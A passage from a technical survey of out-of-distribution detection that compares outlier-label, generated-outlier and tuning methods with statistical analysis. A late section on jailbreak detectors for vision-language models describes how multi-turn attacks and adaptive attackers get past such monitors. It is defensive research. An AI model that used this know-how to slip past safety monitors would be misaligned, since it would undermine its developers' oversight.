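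FPR95 is lower than NegLabel's on all four of the usual sets, and the average falls from 25.40% to 22.37%. The advantage also holds with other CLIP models and word lists. The paper claims the best results to date, but its comparison leaves out CSP, which had already reached 17.51% on the same sets.

The subtraction itself may contribute little. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, so the imitated labels are almost identical to the known names, and E<sub>overlap</sub> is close to the average weight of those names. If they were identical and all the outlier labels formed one group, the correction would leave the order of the images unchanged:

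$$\frac{E_{\text{out}}}{A} = \frac{1}{1-w}\left(\frac{E_{\text{dict}}}{A} - \frac{w}{K}\right)$$

Here A is the total weight of the K known names. As long as the bracket is positive, the corrected score depends only on E<sub>dict</sub>/A, as the uncorrected score does. In the example, the ID image already has the better ratio before the correction, and the correction only widens the gap. Any change in FPR95 must therefore come from the small noise, from averaging over groups, or from the new choice of words. The main experiments don't separate these effects, but the new words are the most obvious explanation.

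### Comparing words with images

Xu and colleagues, who propose InterNeg, attribute the problem to the distance NegLabel uses. CLIP's training compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so two names can be far apart as texts even when one matches pictures of the other. In their example, a photograph of a triceratops matches the outlier label "Amauropelta", the name of a group of ferns, better than it matches "triceratops". In other cases, the correct name matches better than any single outlier label, but many weak matches together outweigh it.

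Their remedy, distance-consistent selection, compares each candidate word with images of the known classes:

1. For each known class, average the CLIP embeddings of 16 training images.
2. Measure the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between this average and the class's own name.
3. Keep a dictionary word only if it is farther from every class average than that class's own name is.
4. Rank the remaining words by how much farther they are, added up over all classes, and take the top 2,000.

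The third step is stricter than NegLabel's percentile because a single known class is enough to exclude a word. It should exclude "African daisy" if that name fits typical daisies better than "daisy" does. It can't exclude "tickseed sunflower", because the flower in one bee picture has little effect on an average over many.

This selection alone lowers average FPR95 on the usual four sets from 25.40% to 24.12%, with a fifth as many labels. Jiang and colleagues had also thought it better to compare words with ID images directly, but their setting provides none. The new rule needs 16,000 ID images for ImageNet-1K, although Xu and colleagues found that the full method works well with four per class. The full method reaches 14.04%, and most of the further reduction comes from outlier labels it creates from test images as they arrive.

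## Training examples made from outlier labels

An outlier label can also serve as a request for examples. An image generator can draw a submarine, and the detector can train on the drawing. This is outlier exposure with generated examples in place of collected ones. If these examples followed the distribution of the real outliers, a classifier trained on them would learn the optimal ranking. The process has up to four steps, each with its own assumption:

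1. Choose a category, or a point between categories. This assumes that the real outliers will resemble the choice.
2. Generate images or text for it, or retrieve them from a large collection. This assumes that the generator knows the category and that its output is about as varied as real examples.
3. Discard examples that belong to a known class. This assumes that some existing test can recognise them, although that is the detector's own task.
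4. Train the detector on the rest. This assumes that it learns what the examples show and not how they came about.

### Learning the words around the label

For NegLabel, the prompt "The nice [word]" works better for far outliers and "a photo of a [word]" for near ones. *LAPT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the wording with two trainable vectors placed before each label. All known names share one pair of vectors and all of NegLabel's outlier labels share another, so training adjusts only four vectors and leaves CLIP unchanged.

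LAPT gets its training images using only the labels. For each known class name and outlier label, it searches about 60 million web images for close matches and uses the image generator SDXL to make others. It keeps a retrieved image if its cosine similarity to the label exceeds 0.3 and otherwise uses a generated one. This filter checks whether an image fits its own label, but not whether it also fits a known class, so a good image of an African daisy would pass as an outlier even if "daisy" is a known class name.

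Training raises the probability of the correct label among all known names and outlier labels. To soften the effect of badly matched images, LAPT also trains on mixtures of an image's embedding and its label's text embedding. A second kind of mixture combines an ID image with an outlier image and mixes their target labels in the same proportion:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, v_{\text{ID}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{out}}, \qquad l_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, l_{\text{ID}} + (1-\lambda)\, l_{\text{out}}$$

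Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and v<sub>mix</sub> is rescaled to length one. With λ = 0.7, a horse mixed with a submarine has a target of 0.7 for "horse" and 0.3 for "submarine". These mixtures fill the space between the known classes and NegLabel's distant labels.

The table compares LAPT with NegLabel on the usual four sets and on OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near outliers from far ones. In the last row, the ID images also include corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of the same classes.

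| Outliers (ImageNet-1K as ID) | NegLabel, FPR95 | LAPT, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual four sets | 25.40 | 23.40 |
| OpenOOD, far | 27.34 | 24.86 |
| OpenOOD, near (SSB-hard and NINCO) | 68.18 | 58.94 |
| OpenOOD, near, with altered ID images | 76.25 | 71.18 |

The nine-point gain on near outliers is large compared with the gains from other changes to NegLabel on such sets. Four vectors can hardly store what thousands of categories look like, so the images probably help mainly by leading to a better wording.

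Zhang and colleagues found that generated images work better than retrieved ones and that combining the two works best. Adding more images per label eventually stopped helping. They suggest that retrieved images often don't match the label, while generated ones match but look too much alike.

### Adding pictures to the label list

Le, He and colleagues, in *DualCnst*, skip the training step and use the generated pictures as additional labels. Stable Diffusion draws every known name and every one of NegLabel's outlier labels. The detector then compares an incoming image with both the name and the picture:

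$$\tilde{s}_i(x) = \alpha\, s_i^{\text{image}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, s_i^{\text{text}}(x)$$

With α = 0.2, the name counts for 80% of the combined similarity and the picture for 20%. The combined similarities replace the text similarities in the known names' share of the softmax. The image similarity is a weighted average over four layers of CLIP's image encoder, with 55% from the final layer and 15% from each of three earlier layers. The earlier layers are meant to capture details such as a zebra's stripes.

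Suppose a steam locomotive has a text similarity of 0.20 to both "garbage truck" and "submarine", and image similarities of 0.50 to the drawn garbage truck and 0.60 to the drawn submarine. The combined similarities are 0.26 and 0.28. If these were the only two labels, the locomotive's score at a temperature of 0.01 would fall from 50% to about 12%.

On the usual four datasets, the images lower NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.40% to 21.45%. The largest drop, from 43.56% to 34.91%, is on Textures, where object names describe the outliers poorly.

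The evidence on near outliers is weaker. With ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, Le and colleagues report an average of 7.45% over the two directions, compared with 11.35% for their own run of NegLabel. But NegLabel's previously reported average on this pair was 4.85%, better than both. MCM also has a slightly higher AUROC than DualCnst in the new comparison (98.29% versus 98.20%).

They argue that averaging several similarities per label reduces random variation and so separates outliers better. The proof assumes that the similarities to the name and to the picture at each layer are independent and have the same distribution. Even if that were true, the weights in use would limit the benefit. The name has a weight of 0.80, the final layer 0.11 and each earlier layer 0.03, so the variance falls only to

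$$0.80^2 + 0.11^2 + 3 \times 0.03^2 \approx 0.65$$

of its value for the name alone. This is equivalent to averaging about 1.5 independent measurements, not five. An image that matches the word "sunflower" will usually match a drawn sunflower too, which reduces the benefit further.

### Redrawing photographs of known classes

Pictures of distant categories leave the region around the known classes empty. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fill it by starting from ID photographs. Their method, SynOOD, works as follows:

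1. LLaVA lists what a photograph shows apart from its main object. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a leaf, a railing and a tourist.
2. A diffusion model redraws the photograph from this list but keeps part of the original composition.
3. An ordinary image classifier scores the result, and the gradient of the score adjusts the noise from which the diffusion model starts. This happens three times.
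4. CLIP matches the finished picture to one of NegLabel's outlier labels.
5. Training adjusts a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and then, separately, the embeddings of the matched outlier labels.

In the published examples, an hourglass turns into sky, clouds and vines, and lipsticks turn into flowers in the same setting.

The third step is less clear than the examples suggest. Li and colleagues say it moves the picture away from its original subject, but the loss they print falls when the classifier's outputs for the known classes rise. Minimising that loss would therefore make the picture more like a known class, and the text prompt would have to remove the panda despite the gradient's opposite effect. This could still produce pictures near the boundary, but not in the way the paper describes.

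An ablation compares these pictures with ordinary drawings of the outlier labels, using the same training procedure.

| Training outliers | Average FPR95, usual four sets |
|---|---|
| None (NegLabel) | 25.40 |
| Pictures drawn from the outlier labels | 21.93 |
| Redrawn photographs of known classes | 14.27 |

Most of the gain thus comes from where the pictures lie, rather than from simply having them. Nearly all of it is on Textures, where FPR95 falls from 43.56% to 22.94%, and Places, where it falls from 35.59% to 12.12%. The Places figure is lower than it should be. If almost 60% of that set overlaps with ImageNet classes, as estimated, a detector that accepts only 12% of the images must wrongly reject at least about four-fifths of the overlapping ones. This is possibly because the redrawn photographs keep the scenery and remove the object, which may teach the detector to reject scenery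 even when the scene, such as a beach, is a known class.

SynOOD also helps less with near outliers, for which it was designed, than with far ones. FPR95 falls from 25.73% to 17.11% on OpenOOD's far sets, but only from 74.74% to 71.68% on the near sets. These near sets include ImageNet-O, which LAPT's do not, so the two methods' near results aren't directly comparable.

### Outlier text for text classifiers

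The same approach works for text, where a language model can write the examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 70B. For near outliers, the prompt contains ID examples. For far outliers, the model writes a few examples of the other domain, then imitates them in a second request. A filter removes texts that are invalid, repetitive or the wrong length, but it doesn't check for ID content.

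The detector is the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned to sort text into two known classes and one outlier class. The table compares it with the best of four detectors trained without outliers and with the same model trained on real outliers. The ID data are either online comments, sorted by toxicity, or question-and-answer pairs about unethical behaviour, sorted by harmfulness.

| ID data | Outliers | No outliers, FPR95 | Generated outliers, FPR95 | Real outliers, FPR95 |
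|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 96.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Comments | Programming problems | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.89 | 10.16 | 0.06 |
| Comments | ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 83.83 | 12.66 | 4.79 |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71 | 55.78 | 22.00 |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.67 | 66.38 | 50.56 |

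Generated text is as good as real text when the outliers are far from the in-distribution data, but clearly worse when they are near it. With a smaller generator, Llama 3 8B, the rates are still 0% on maths problems and 13.62% on film reviews.

These results seem to rely on knowing which outliers to expect, because Abbas and colleagues appear to generate a separate training set for each test set. One experiment partly removes this advantage. A detector trained on imitations of ToxiGen and of maths problems, but not of programming problems, still caught all the programming problems at the 95% threshold. However, programming problems are about as unlike online comments as maths problems are, so this is weak evidence that the detector would catch unexpected outliers close to the ID data.

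### Generated outliers that show known classes

The main objection to all of these methods is that a generated outlier may be ID. For example, one of SynOOD's pictures shows a cheeseburger taken apart into its ingredients. A person might still call it a cheeseburger, but training on it teaches the detector to reject it. Training on such examples can change how the detector treats a whole class, whereas an overlapping label used only as a name lowers the scores of some ID images.

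In text experiments by Abbas and colleagues, training on generated examples about sex, drugs and weapons lowered accuracy on the original harmfulness task from 83.54% to 68.91%. Training on real outliers lowered it to 73.52%, so most of the loss comes from the similarity between the outliers and the original task's text rather than from poor generation.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, addressed the problem in 2023 for generators that learn from ID images alone and use no outlier labels. They first confirmed that FPR95 rises with the share of generated outliers that show known classes. Their method, ATOL, then avoids having to find and remove these pictures:

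1. The generator turns random vectors into images. ATOL places one centre per known class among these vectors, treats the vectors near a centre as "auxiliary ID" and treats the rest as auxiliary outliers.
2. It trains the generator to preserve distances, so that the two groups of vectors produce separate groups of images.
3. It trains the classifier to give auxiliary ID images the class of their centre and to spread its probability evenly on auxiliary outliers. The classifier also continues to learn from real ID images.
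4. It moves the classifier's features for auxiliary ID images towards those of real images with the same class.

If the last step succeeds completely, the classifier can't distinguish real ID images from auxiliary ID images. Since it separates the auxiliary ID images from the auxiliary outliers, it must also separate the real ID images from those outliers. This holds whatever the auxiliary images look like.

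| FPR95 | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | ImageNet as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five earlier generator-based methods | 26.68 | 70.73 | 72.50 |
| ATOL | 14.66 | 55.22 | 51.80 |

Without the fourth step, FPR95 rises to 22.29% on CIFAR-10 and 74.20% on CIFAR-100. A generator with random weights still gives 20.78% and 65.69%, better than the earlier methods with trained generators. The outliers therefore don't have to be realistic, although a stronger generator lowers FPR95 to 8.61% and 36.72%.

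The argument explains how real ID images are protected, but it is incomplete. If an auxiliary outlier shows a horse, the classifier can separate it from real horses only by something other than the horse, such as an unusual background or traces of the generator.

Such traces are a second objection, which applies to some methods more than others. SynOOD trains on real ID photographs and generated outliers, so any trace of the diffusion model marks an image as an outlier. Abbas and colleagues likewise contrast human comments with text generated by Llama. This may improve their result on ToxiGen, because a language model also wrote the statements in that dataset. DualCnst is the least exposed, since the same generator produces images for both the known classes and the outliers. LAPT is in between. If fewer good photographs can be found for its obscure outlier labels than for the known class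 names, generated images will be more common among the outliers.

Most of the test outliers are real photographs or text written by people, so detectors that had learned only the generator's traces wouldn't get better at detecting them. The traces could still reduce the gains. Researchers could check this directly by having the generator redraw ID images without changing their subject and counting how many the detector rejects.

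### Generated examples compared with names alone

All three image methods and CSP start from NegLabel's outlier labels. CSP adds only broader names to them, so readers can compare the value of better names with that of images.

| Method | What it adds to NegLabel | Average FPR95, usual four sets |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | Nothing | 25.40 |
| LAPT | Images for each label, tuning of four vectors | 23.40 |
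| DualCnst | Pictures of each label, no training | 21.45 |
| CSP | Broader names | 17.51 |
| SynOOD | 50,000 ID photographs, as many redrawn ones, training | 14.27 |

Broader names help more than pictures of the existing labels and take almost no extra work. Only SynOOD does better. Li and colleagues report that it beats NegLabel by eleven points, but its advantage over CSP is about three. SynOOD also needs real ID images and a classifier trained on the known classes, while the other four methods need only the class names.

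Most of the extra computation happens before deployment. For ImageNet-1K, DualCnst generates images for about 11,000 labels, and SynOOD redraws each photograph three times. At test time, SynOOD takes less than two milliseconds per image. Changing the outliers later means generating new examples and training again, whereas a method that uses only names needs just a text embedding for each new name.

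Pictures can represent outliers that have no convenient name, such as an hourglass-shaped arrangement of clouds and vines, but a name can cover many appearances that a few pictures would miss. For fine-grained outliers, the generator would have to reproduce small differences, such as those between two species of bird. Le and colleagues tested DualCnst with bird species as ID, but on far outliers, where its average FPR95 was 0.13%, the same as NegLabel's.

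## When the outliers that arrive are not the ones that were named

A likelihood-ratio test is optimal only against the alternative it was built for. In the earlier example with normal distributions, ID images follow N(0, 1), and the best test for outliers from N(3, 1) flags every x above 1.645. If the outliers that arrive follow N(−3, 1) instead, they are just as far from the ID images, but the test catches only about two in a million and still flags 5% of ID images by mistake. The low-density test catches 85% of these outliers because it doesn't assume which side they are on.

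| Outliers that arrive | Power of the test built for N(3, 1) | Power of the low-density test |
|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| N(1, 1) | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| N(−1, 1) | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| N(−3, 1) | 0.0002% | 85.1% |

A wrong alternative can thus be worse than none, but some errors are harmless. For outliers from N(m, 1), the likelihood ratio is e<sup>mx − m²/2</sup>, which rises with x for every positive m. The same cut-off is therefore best whether m is 1, 3 or 5, so the proxy only has to get the sign of m right. Similarly, the label "submarine" helped detect steam locomotives, though it was the wrong name.

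Outlier labels fail when they match ID images more often than they match the outliers that arrive. Suppose that, in the binomial model behind NegLabel, each label matches an ID image with probability 0.10 and an outlier with probability 0.08. With 100 labels, FPR95 is 99.5%, worse than the 95% of random guessing, and adding more labels raises it further.

Cao and colleagues report a mild real case in their CIFAR tests. Averaged over four outlier sets, EOE lowers MCM's FPR95 from 15.50% to 7.01% with CIFAR-10 as ID and from 75.11% to 62.45% with CIFAR-100. But on house numbers, it raises FPR95 from 3.98% to 5.78% with CIFAR-10 and from 64.45% to 68.47% with CIFAR-100. A language model prompted for things that resemble animals and vehicles is unlikely to suggest house numbers. Fort and colleagues could add the word "number" only because they knew which outliers would be in the test.

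### Imagined names and true names

Comparing EOE with a detector that has the true outlier names on its list shows how much EOE loses by using guessed names. The last column below gives the share of the possible improvement over MCM that the guessed names achieve.

| Test | MCM, FPR95 | EOE, FPR95 | True names, FPR95 | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: birds, cars, food or pets against Places | 2.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 98% |
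| ImageNet-1K against Places | 44.71 | 30.16 | 13.24 | 46% |
| ImageNet-1K against Textures | 57.85 | 57.53 | 24.29 | 1% |
| Near: ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, both directions | 11.20 | 9.07 | 0.20 | 19% |
| Fine-grained: half of each dataset against the other half | 68.72 | 60.52 | 40.01 | 29% |

The language model's guessed names work almost perfectly in the first test, where even MCM makes few errors. In the other four tests, they achieve less than half of what the true names do.

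For fine-grained outliers, the benefit of using the true names varies by dataset. On food, FPR95 falls from 37.95% to 11.34%, so the language model mostly failed to generate the right dishes. FPR95 falls less on cars, from 76.83% to 58.31%, and on birds, from 74.74% to 61.23%.

When the outlier list contains the true name of every outlier class, detection is close to ordinary classification. CLIP has to match an outlier car to one of the 98 outlier names instead of one of the 98 in-distribution names. If it confuses an outlier car model with a similar in-distribution one, a better list can't help. This confusion is a likely reason for the remaining error on cars and birds.

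But such confusion may not account for all of the error that remains with true names. Jiang and colleagues used a different score and got an FPR95 of 25.32% on Places, compared with 13.24% here. The two results were almost equal on Textures. Differences in the score, the sentences around the names or the version of the list could explain the gap on Places. A better score might lower the error with true names, so that error is only an upper limit on the error from images that CLIP cannot distinguish.

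### How much weight to give the outlier labels

EOE's score is the probability of the best-matching known name minus β times the probability of the best-matching outlier label. At β = 1, the score depends almost entirely on how much better the known name matches than the outlier label.

That lead can be tiny for an ID image. In the published examples, "deer" is one of the language model's look-alikes for "horse", and the ten-class list also contains "antelope". Suppose a photograph of an antelope has a similarity of 0.28 to "antelope" and 0.27 to "deer". A photograph of a steam locomotive has a similarity of 0.18 to "garbage truck", and this time no outlier label like "submarine" fits it. All other similarities are 0.10, and there are again 30 outlier labels.

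| β | Antelope (ID), score | Locomotive (outlier), score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0296 | 0.0270 |
| 0.25 | 0.0223 | 0.0208 |
| 0.5 | 0.0150 | 0.0146 |
| 0.75 | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0021 |

In this invented case, the detector ranks the two images correctly up to β = 0.5 and wrongly from 0.75 on. A larger β increases both the benefit of a label that fits the outliers and the damage from a label that fits ID images.

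Cao and colleagues measured both effects by running EOE with five values of β. The ImageNet-1K, food and pet rows use 500 outlier labels.

| Outliers | MCM, FPR95 | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K: iNaturalist plants | 30.92 | 24.34 | 12.29 | 8.20 | 7.14 | 7.47 |
| ImageNet-1K: SUN scenes | 37.59 | 31.04 | 20.40 | 16.96 | 16.55 | 17.92 |
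| ImageNet-1K: Places scenes | 44.71 | 38.92 | 30.16 | 26.69 | 26.31 | 28.04 |
| ImageNet-1K: Textures | 57.85 | 55.87 | 57.53 | 62.23 | 68.18 | 75.04 |
| Near, one label per class | 11.20 | 10.25 | 8.40 | 11.47 | 21.83 | 47.02 |
| Near, ten labels per class | 11.20 | 12.68 | 9.92 | 8.78 | 11.68 | 24.52 |
| Fine-grained: food | 43.38 | 41.13 | 37.95 | 37.50 | 40.60 | 45.39 |
| Fine-grained: pets | 63.92 | 59.90 | 52.55 | 44.53 | 38.03 | 36.57 |

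No value of β suits all of these outliers. A higher β helps with plants and scenes, which the labels for ImageNet-1K mostly describe. On Textures, it raises FPR95 by 19 points, because the labels rarely fit the outliers but still lower the scores of some ID images. For near outliers with one label per class, β = 1 gives more than four times MCM's error, but for pets it is the best of the five settings.

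The choice of β can also reverse a comparison between methods. On the fine-grained tests, EOE's average FPR95 is 60.52% at β = 0.25, which is worse than CLIPN's 56.05%, but it falls to 54.52% at β = 0.75, which is better. Some of the gap between imagined and true names may also come from β rather than the names. On pets, the true names give an FPR95 of 29.17%, and raising β closes most of the gap to that figure without changing any labels.

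### Choices that depend on the outliers

Cao and colleagues recommend a β between 0.25 and 0.5, based on these same test outliers. Their main results use 0.25 throughout rather than the best value for each test, although 0.5 would have lowered the ImageNet-1K average from 30.09% to 28.52%. But someone who has no outliers cannot produce such a table, and a different collection of outliers might have led to a different recommendation.

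Cao and colleagues list as one of EOE's advantages that it needs no prior knowledge of the outliers, but they concede that choosing among its three prompts requires some. To test how much this matters, they used the far prompt for everything.

| Test | MCM, FPR95 | EOE with the matching prompt, FPR95 | EOE with the far prompt, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 as ID, ImageNet-20 as outliers | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.47 |
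| ImageNet-20 as ID, ImageNet-10 as outliers | 17.40 | 13.93 | 11.40 |
| Birds, half against half | 83.58 | 74.74 | 77.84 |
| Cars, half against half | 83.99 | 76.83 | 76.24 |
| Food, half against half | 43.38 | 37.95 | 39.98 |
| Pets, half against half | 63.92 | 52.55 | 67.27 |
| Average | 49.55 | 43.37 | 46.37 |

About half of the average improvement over MCM remains. The far prompt is worse than MCM on two of the six tests, and on pets a gain of 11 points becomes a loss of 3. On two other tests, it beats the prompt designed for the task. The authors consider the assumption a minor restriction, which is reasonable for their near tests but not for pets.

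Less visible choices can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues, for example, compared sentence templates for NegLabel on the same outlier sets they used for their main results. Even a developer who tunes nothing on these sets knows from earlier papers that they contain plants, scenes and textures. The worked example in EOE's far prompt suits these sets, perhaps because of that knowledge. Reusing a benchmark for years also favours methods that happen to suit it, because researchers build on whatever did well there.

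A method can therefore run without outlier images and still depend on real outliers through its developers' decisions. Readers can check whether the developers could have made each decision using only ID images and class names. EOE's extra similarity filter for ImageNet-20 could pass this test, because a developer can see from ID images alone that too many of those images match outlier labels.

### Tuning a detector on ID data alone

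Other detectors have settings like β, and developers often choose them using a separate set of outliers. The OpenOOD benchmark supplies validation images for this purpose, taken from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and from TinyImageNet for CIFAR. Both collections also appear among the test outliers, so the tuning images come from the same source as some of the test images.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different sets from OpenOOD and found that the choice of set affected FPR95 enough to change which detector performed best. They then compared three kinds of tuning outliers that need no collected data: random noise, ID images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier, and images of known classes withheld from training.

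The five detectors in this comparison use the internal features of an ordinary image classifier. ReAct caps large values, ASH removes small ones, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples. VRA and PLF reshape the values with adjustable curves. The comparison uses CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution (ID) data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise, AUROC | Tuned on altered ID images, AUROC | Tuned on withheld classes, AUROC |
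|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 69.80 | 75.13 | 78.16 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.42 | 79.17 | 76.49 |
| KNN | 1 | 76.24 | 76.24 | 76.65 |
| VRA | 3 | 61.08 | 75.07 | 77.40 |
| PLF | 7 | 65.44 | 77.99 | 78.72 |

ASH ranks best of the five detectors when tuned on noise but worst when tuned on withheld classes, while PLF goes from second worst to best. So a published ranking of detectors can depend on an arbitrary choice of tuning images. PLF has seven settings, which give it the most freedom to adapt to features of noise that real outliers don't share.

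The proposal of Mondal and colleagues is to use withheld classes in all cases:

1. Choose M of the known classes at random and train a new classifier on the others.
2. Treat images of the M withheld classes as outliers and images of the remaining classes as ID.
3. Repeat this with several random choices of classes, and draw several tuning sets for each.
4. Find the settings with the highest AUROC on average over all these sets.
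5. Do the same for other values of M, draw fresh tuning sets, and keep the value of M whose settings do best on them.
6. Apply the chosen settings to the original classifier, which knows all the classes.

The withheld classes contain real photographs from the same source as the ID data, and the new classifiers were not trained on them. If M is too small, the withheld classes cover too few kinds of outlier, and if it is too large, the new classifiers differ too much from the original. The procedure used 50 new classifiers for CIFAR-10, ten for each M from 1 to 5. For ImageNet-1K, it used 30 per type of network, with M between 50 and 300.

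A weakness of step 5 is that different values of M create tasks of different difficulty, so a higher AUROC may only mean that the withheld classes were easier to detect. However, M made little difference for most detectors. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, no detector's average AUROC changed by more than 2.2 points between values of M.

Withheld classes improved most clearly on noise and altered images for PLF, where they gave the best AUROC on 10 of 12 combinations of ID data and outliers in the CIFAR tests and 12 of 15 in the ImageNet tests. (According to the text, they were best on all five outlier sets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but the table shows three.) For VRA, they were best on 10 of 12 and 7 of 15. Results were mixed for the detectors with a single setting.

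Compared with tuning on OpenOOD's real outliers, the new procedure does slightly better on near outliers and worse on far ones. With 200 or 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID, its near AUROC was higher in eight of ten cases, usually by less than a point, and its far AUROC was lower in all ten, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. OpenOOD's tuning has an advantage on far outliers because one of the far test sets is OpenImage-O. But withheld classes are themselves near outliers, so settings chosen on them should suit near outliers best. The procedure still relies on a proxy alternative, though a more relevant one than the arbitrary proxy it replaces.

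Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers, but a user could apply the same idea to choose EOE's β. The user would remove some known class names from the list, request outlier labels for the rest, and choose the β that best separates images of the removed classes from images of the remaining ones. This would require labelled ID images, but each repetition would take little compute because CLIP would need no retraining. A β chosen this way could still be wrong for textures.

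### Outliers chosen by an attacker

In all these tests, the outliers were fixed in advance, and nobody selected them to defeat the detector. In jailbreak detection, the null hypothesis is that a prompt is harmless, and an attacker chooses the outliers, which are prompts designed to make an AI model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse.

One approach flags any prompt that differs from known harmless ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests such a detector, JailDAM, on new kinds of harmless prompts, including questions about medical images. Its AUROC falls from 91.3% to 70.6%. The share of flagged prompts that are malicious falls from 95% to 57%, because JailDAM treats unfamiliar prompts as harmful. Flagging everything unfamiliar is the goal for an image classifier, but in a jailbreak detector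 it blocks legitimate users.

The paper therefore adds examples of malicious prompts. Its detector reads the protected model's internal features just before the model starts to answer and condenses them to 256 numbers. One version then compares two distances:

$$S(x) = r_{\text{harmless}}(x) - r_{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

Here r is the distance to the 50th-nearest harmless or malicious training example, and a high score means the prompt is probably malicious. A second version fits normal distributions to the training datasets and compares distances to those distributions.

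The paper justifies both scores with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, as approximations of the log-likelihood ratio between malicious and harmless prompts. The approximation is loose. A standard estimate takes the density around a point in d dimensions to be proportional to 1/r<sup>d</sup>, which gives

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{malicious}}(x)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(x)} \approx d\,\log\frac{r_{\text{harmless}}(x)}{r_{\text{malicious}}(x)} + \text{constant}$$

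This depends on the ratio of the distances rather than their difference, and the two can rank prompts differently. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2 and a difference of 0.10, while distances of 1.0 and 0.85 have a smaller ratio, 1.18, but a larger difference, 0.15.

Even with the exact ratio, a more serious problem would remain: the lemma assumes one fixed alternative, here the distribution of the malicious training examples, but attackers can choose their prompts after the detector is in place. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who learns that the test flags only values above 1.645 can send values below it, which the test will miss regardless of its power against the original outliers.

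The detector performs well on attacks that resemble the training examples in some way. With LLaVA as the protected model, AUROC averaged 97.7% for the first version and 98.6% for the second. At its chosen threshold, the second caught 97.2% of malicious prompts but also flagged 15.2% of harmless ones. Most of the malicious test prompts came from collections that the training set did not include, so the detector generalises beyond its examples. Training deliberately excluded one type of attack, but that type made up only 150 of the 900 malicious test prompts, and the main results do not report it separately.

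Another experiment used attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, where the requests seem harmless at first and gradually become more malicious. Both versions failed to detect these attacks without training examples of this kind. Adding five to ten examples improved detection sharply, and detection remained reliable on the original test data.

All of these attacks came from existing collections, so the experiments measure how well the detector transfers to other fixed attacks. They do not measure how it performs against an attacker who studies it and adapts, a risk the paper acknowledges. Adding a few examples of a missed attack can quickly improve the detector, but the defender first has to notice the attack.

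## When nothing is known about the outliers

A user who doesn't know which categories the outliers will come from has to consider many possible outlier distributions. Statisticians call a single distribution, such as N(3, 1), a simple alternative, and a set of candidate distributions a composite alternative. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test for a simple alternative, but a composite alternative usually has no single best test.

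### One test for many alternatives

A test is uniformly most powerful if, for every distribution in the set, no test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has greater power. Against any single distribution, the best test flags the images with the highest likelihood ratio. The proof of the lemma shows that an equally powerful test can differ from it only on images whose ratio equals the cut-off k. The same test can therefore be best against two distributions at every false-alarm rate only if both ratios rank the images in the same order.

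Normal distributions with variance 1 and positive means meet this condition, because all their likelihood ratios rise with x. Including negative means violates it, because their ratios fall as x rises. Flagging every x beyond ±1.96 is equally powerful against N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1), but less powerful against either than the test designed for that distribution.

Image categories also fail the condition. The best test for steam locomotives ranks a picture of a train far above a picture of a zebra, and the best test for zebras does the opposite.

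Papers on OOD detection sometimes use "uniformly most powerful" more loosely. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025), which is about detecting unknown objects in driving scenes, uses it to describe the likelihood-ratio test between one ID distribution and one outlier distribution. The word "uniformly" adds nothing when there is only one alternative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a most powerful test for each alternative separately, and these tests generally differ.

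They acknowledge that the true outlier distribution is unknown, since it would have to represent every class outside the training set. Their proxy consists of objects cut from another dataset and pasted into driving scenes. An ordinary classifier trained to separate ID features from proxy features was overconfident on features unlike either. Theirs instead outputs an amount of evidence for each side, e<sub>in</sub> and e<sub>out</sub>, and estimates

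$$P(\text{out} \mid x) = \frac{e_{\text{out}} + 1}{e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}} + 2}$$

With no evidence for either side, the probability is 50% and the estimated likelihood ratio is 1. Most in-distribution pixels should have a ratio well below 1, so the detector can still flag an object that resembles neither the known classes nor the pasted objects. Hölle and colleagues report that this estimator consistently beats an ordinary one on five benchmarks. However, the approach depends on the classifier producing little evidence on unfamiliar features, which the lemma doesn't guarantee.

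One proxy might also work well against many kinds of outliers without being the best against any of them. Zhang and Wischik call this the generalisation of a proxy and leave open how to achieve it. They suspect that real images make better proxies than altered ID images because real images are more similar to the test outliers. If so, their advantage depends on which outliers the test contains.

### Every detector fails against some outliers

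Without any restriction on the outliers, no detector can guarantee anything. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove this in a few lines. Let α be the detector's false-alarm rate, and suppose that half of the incoming images are outliers. The probability of a wrong decision is then

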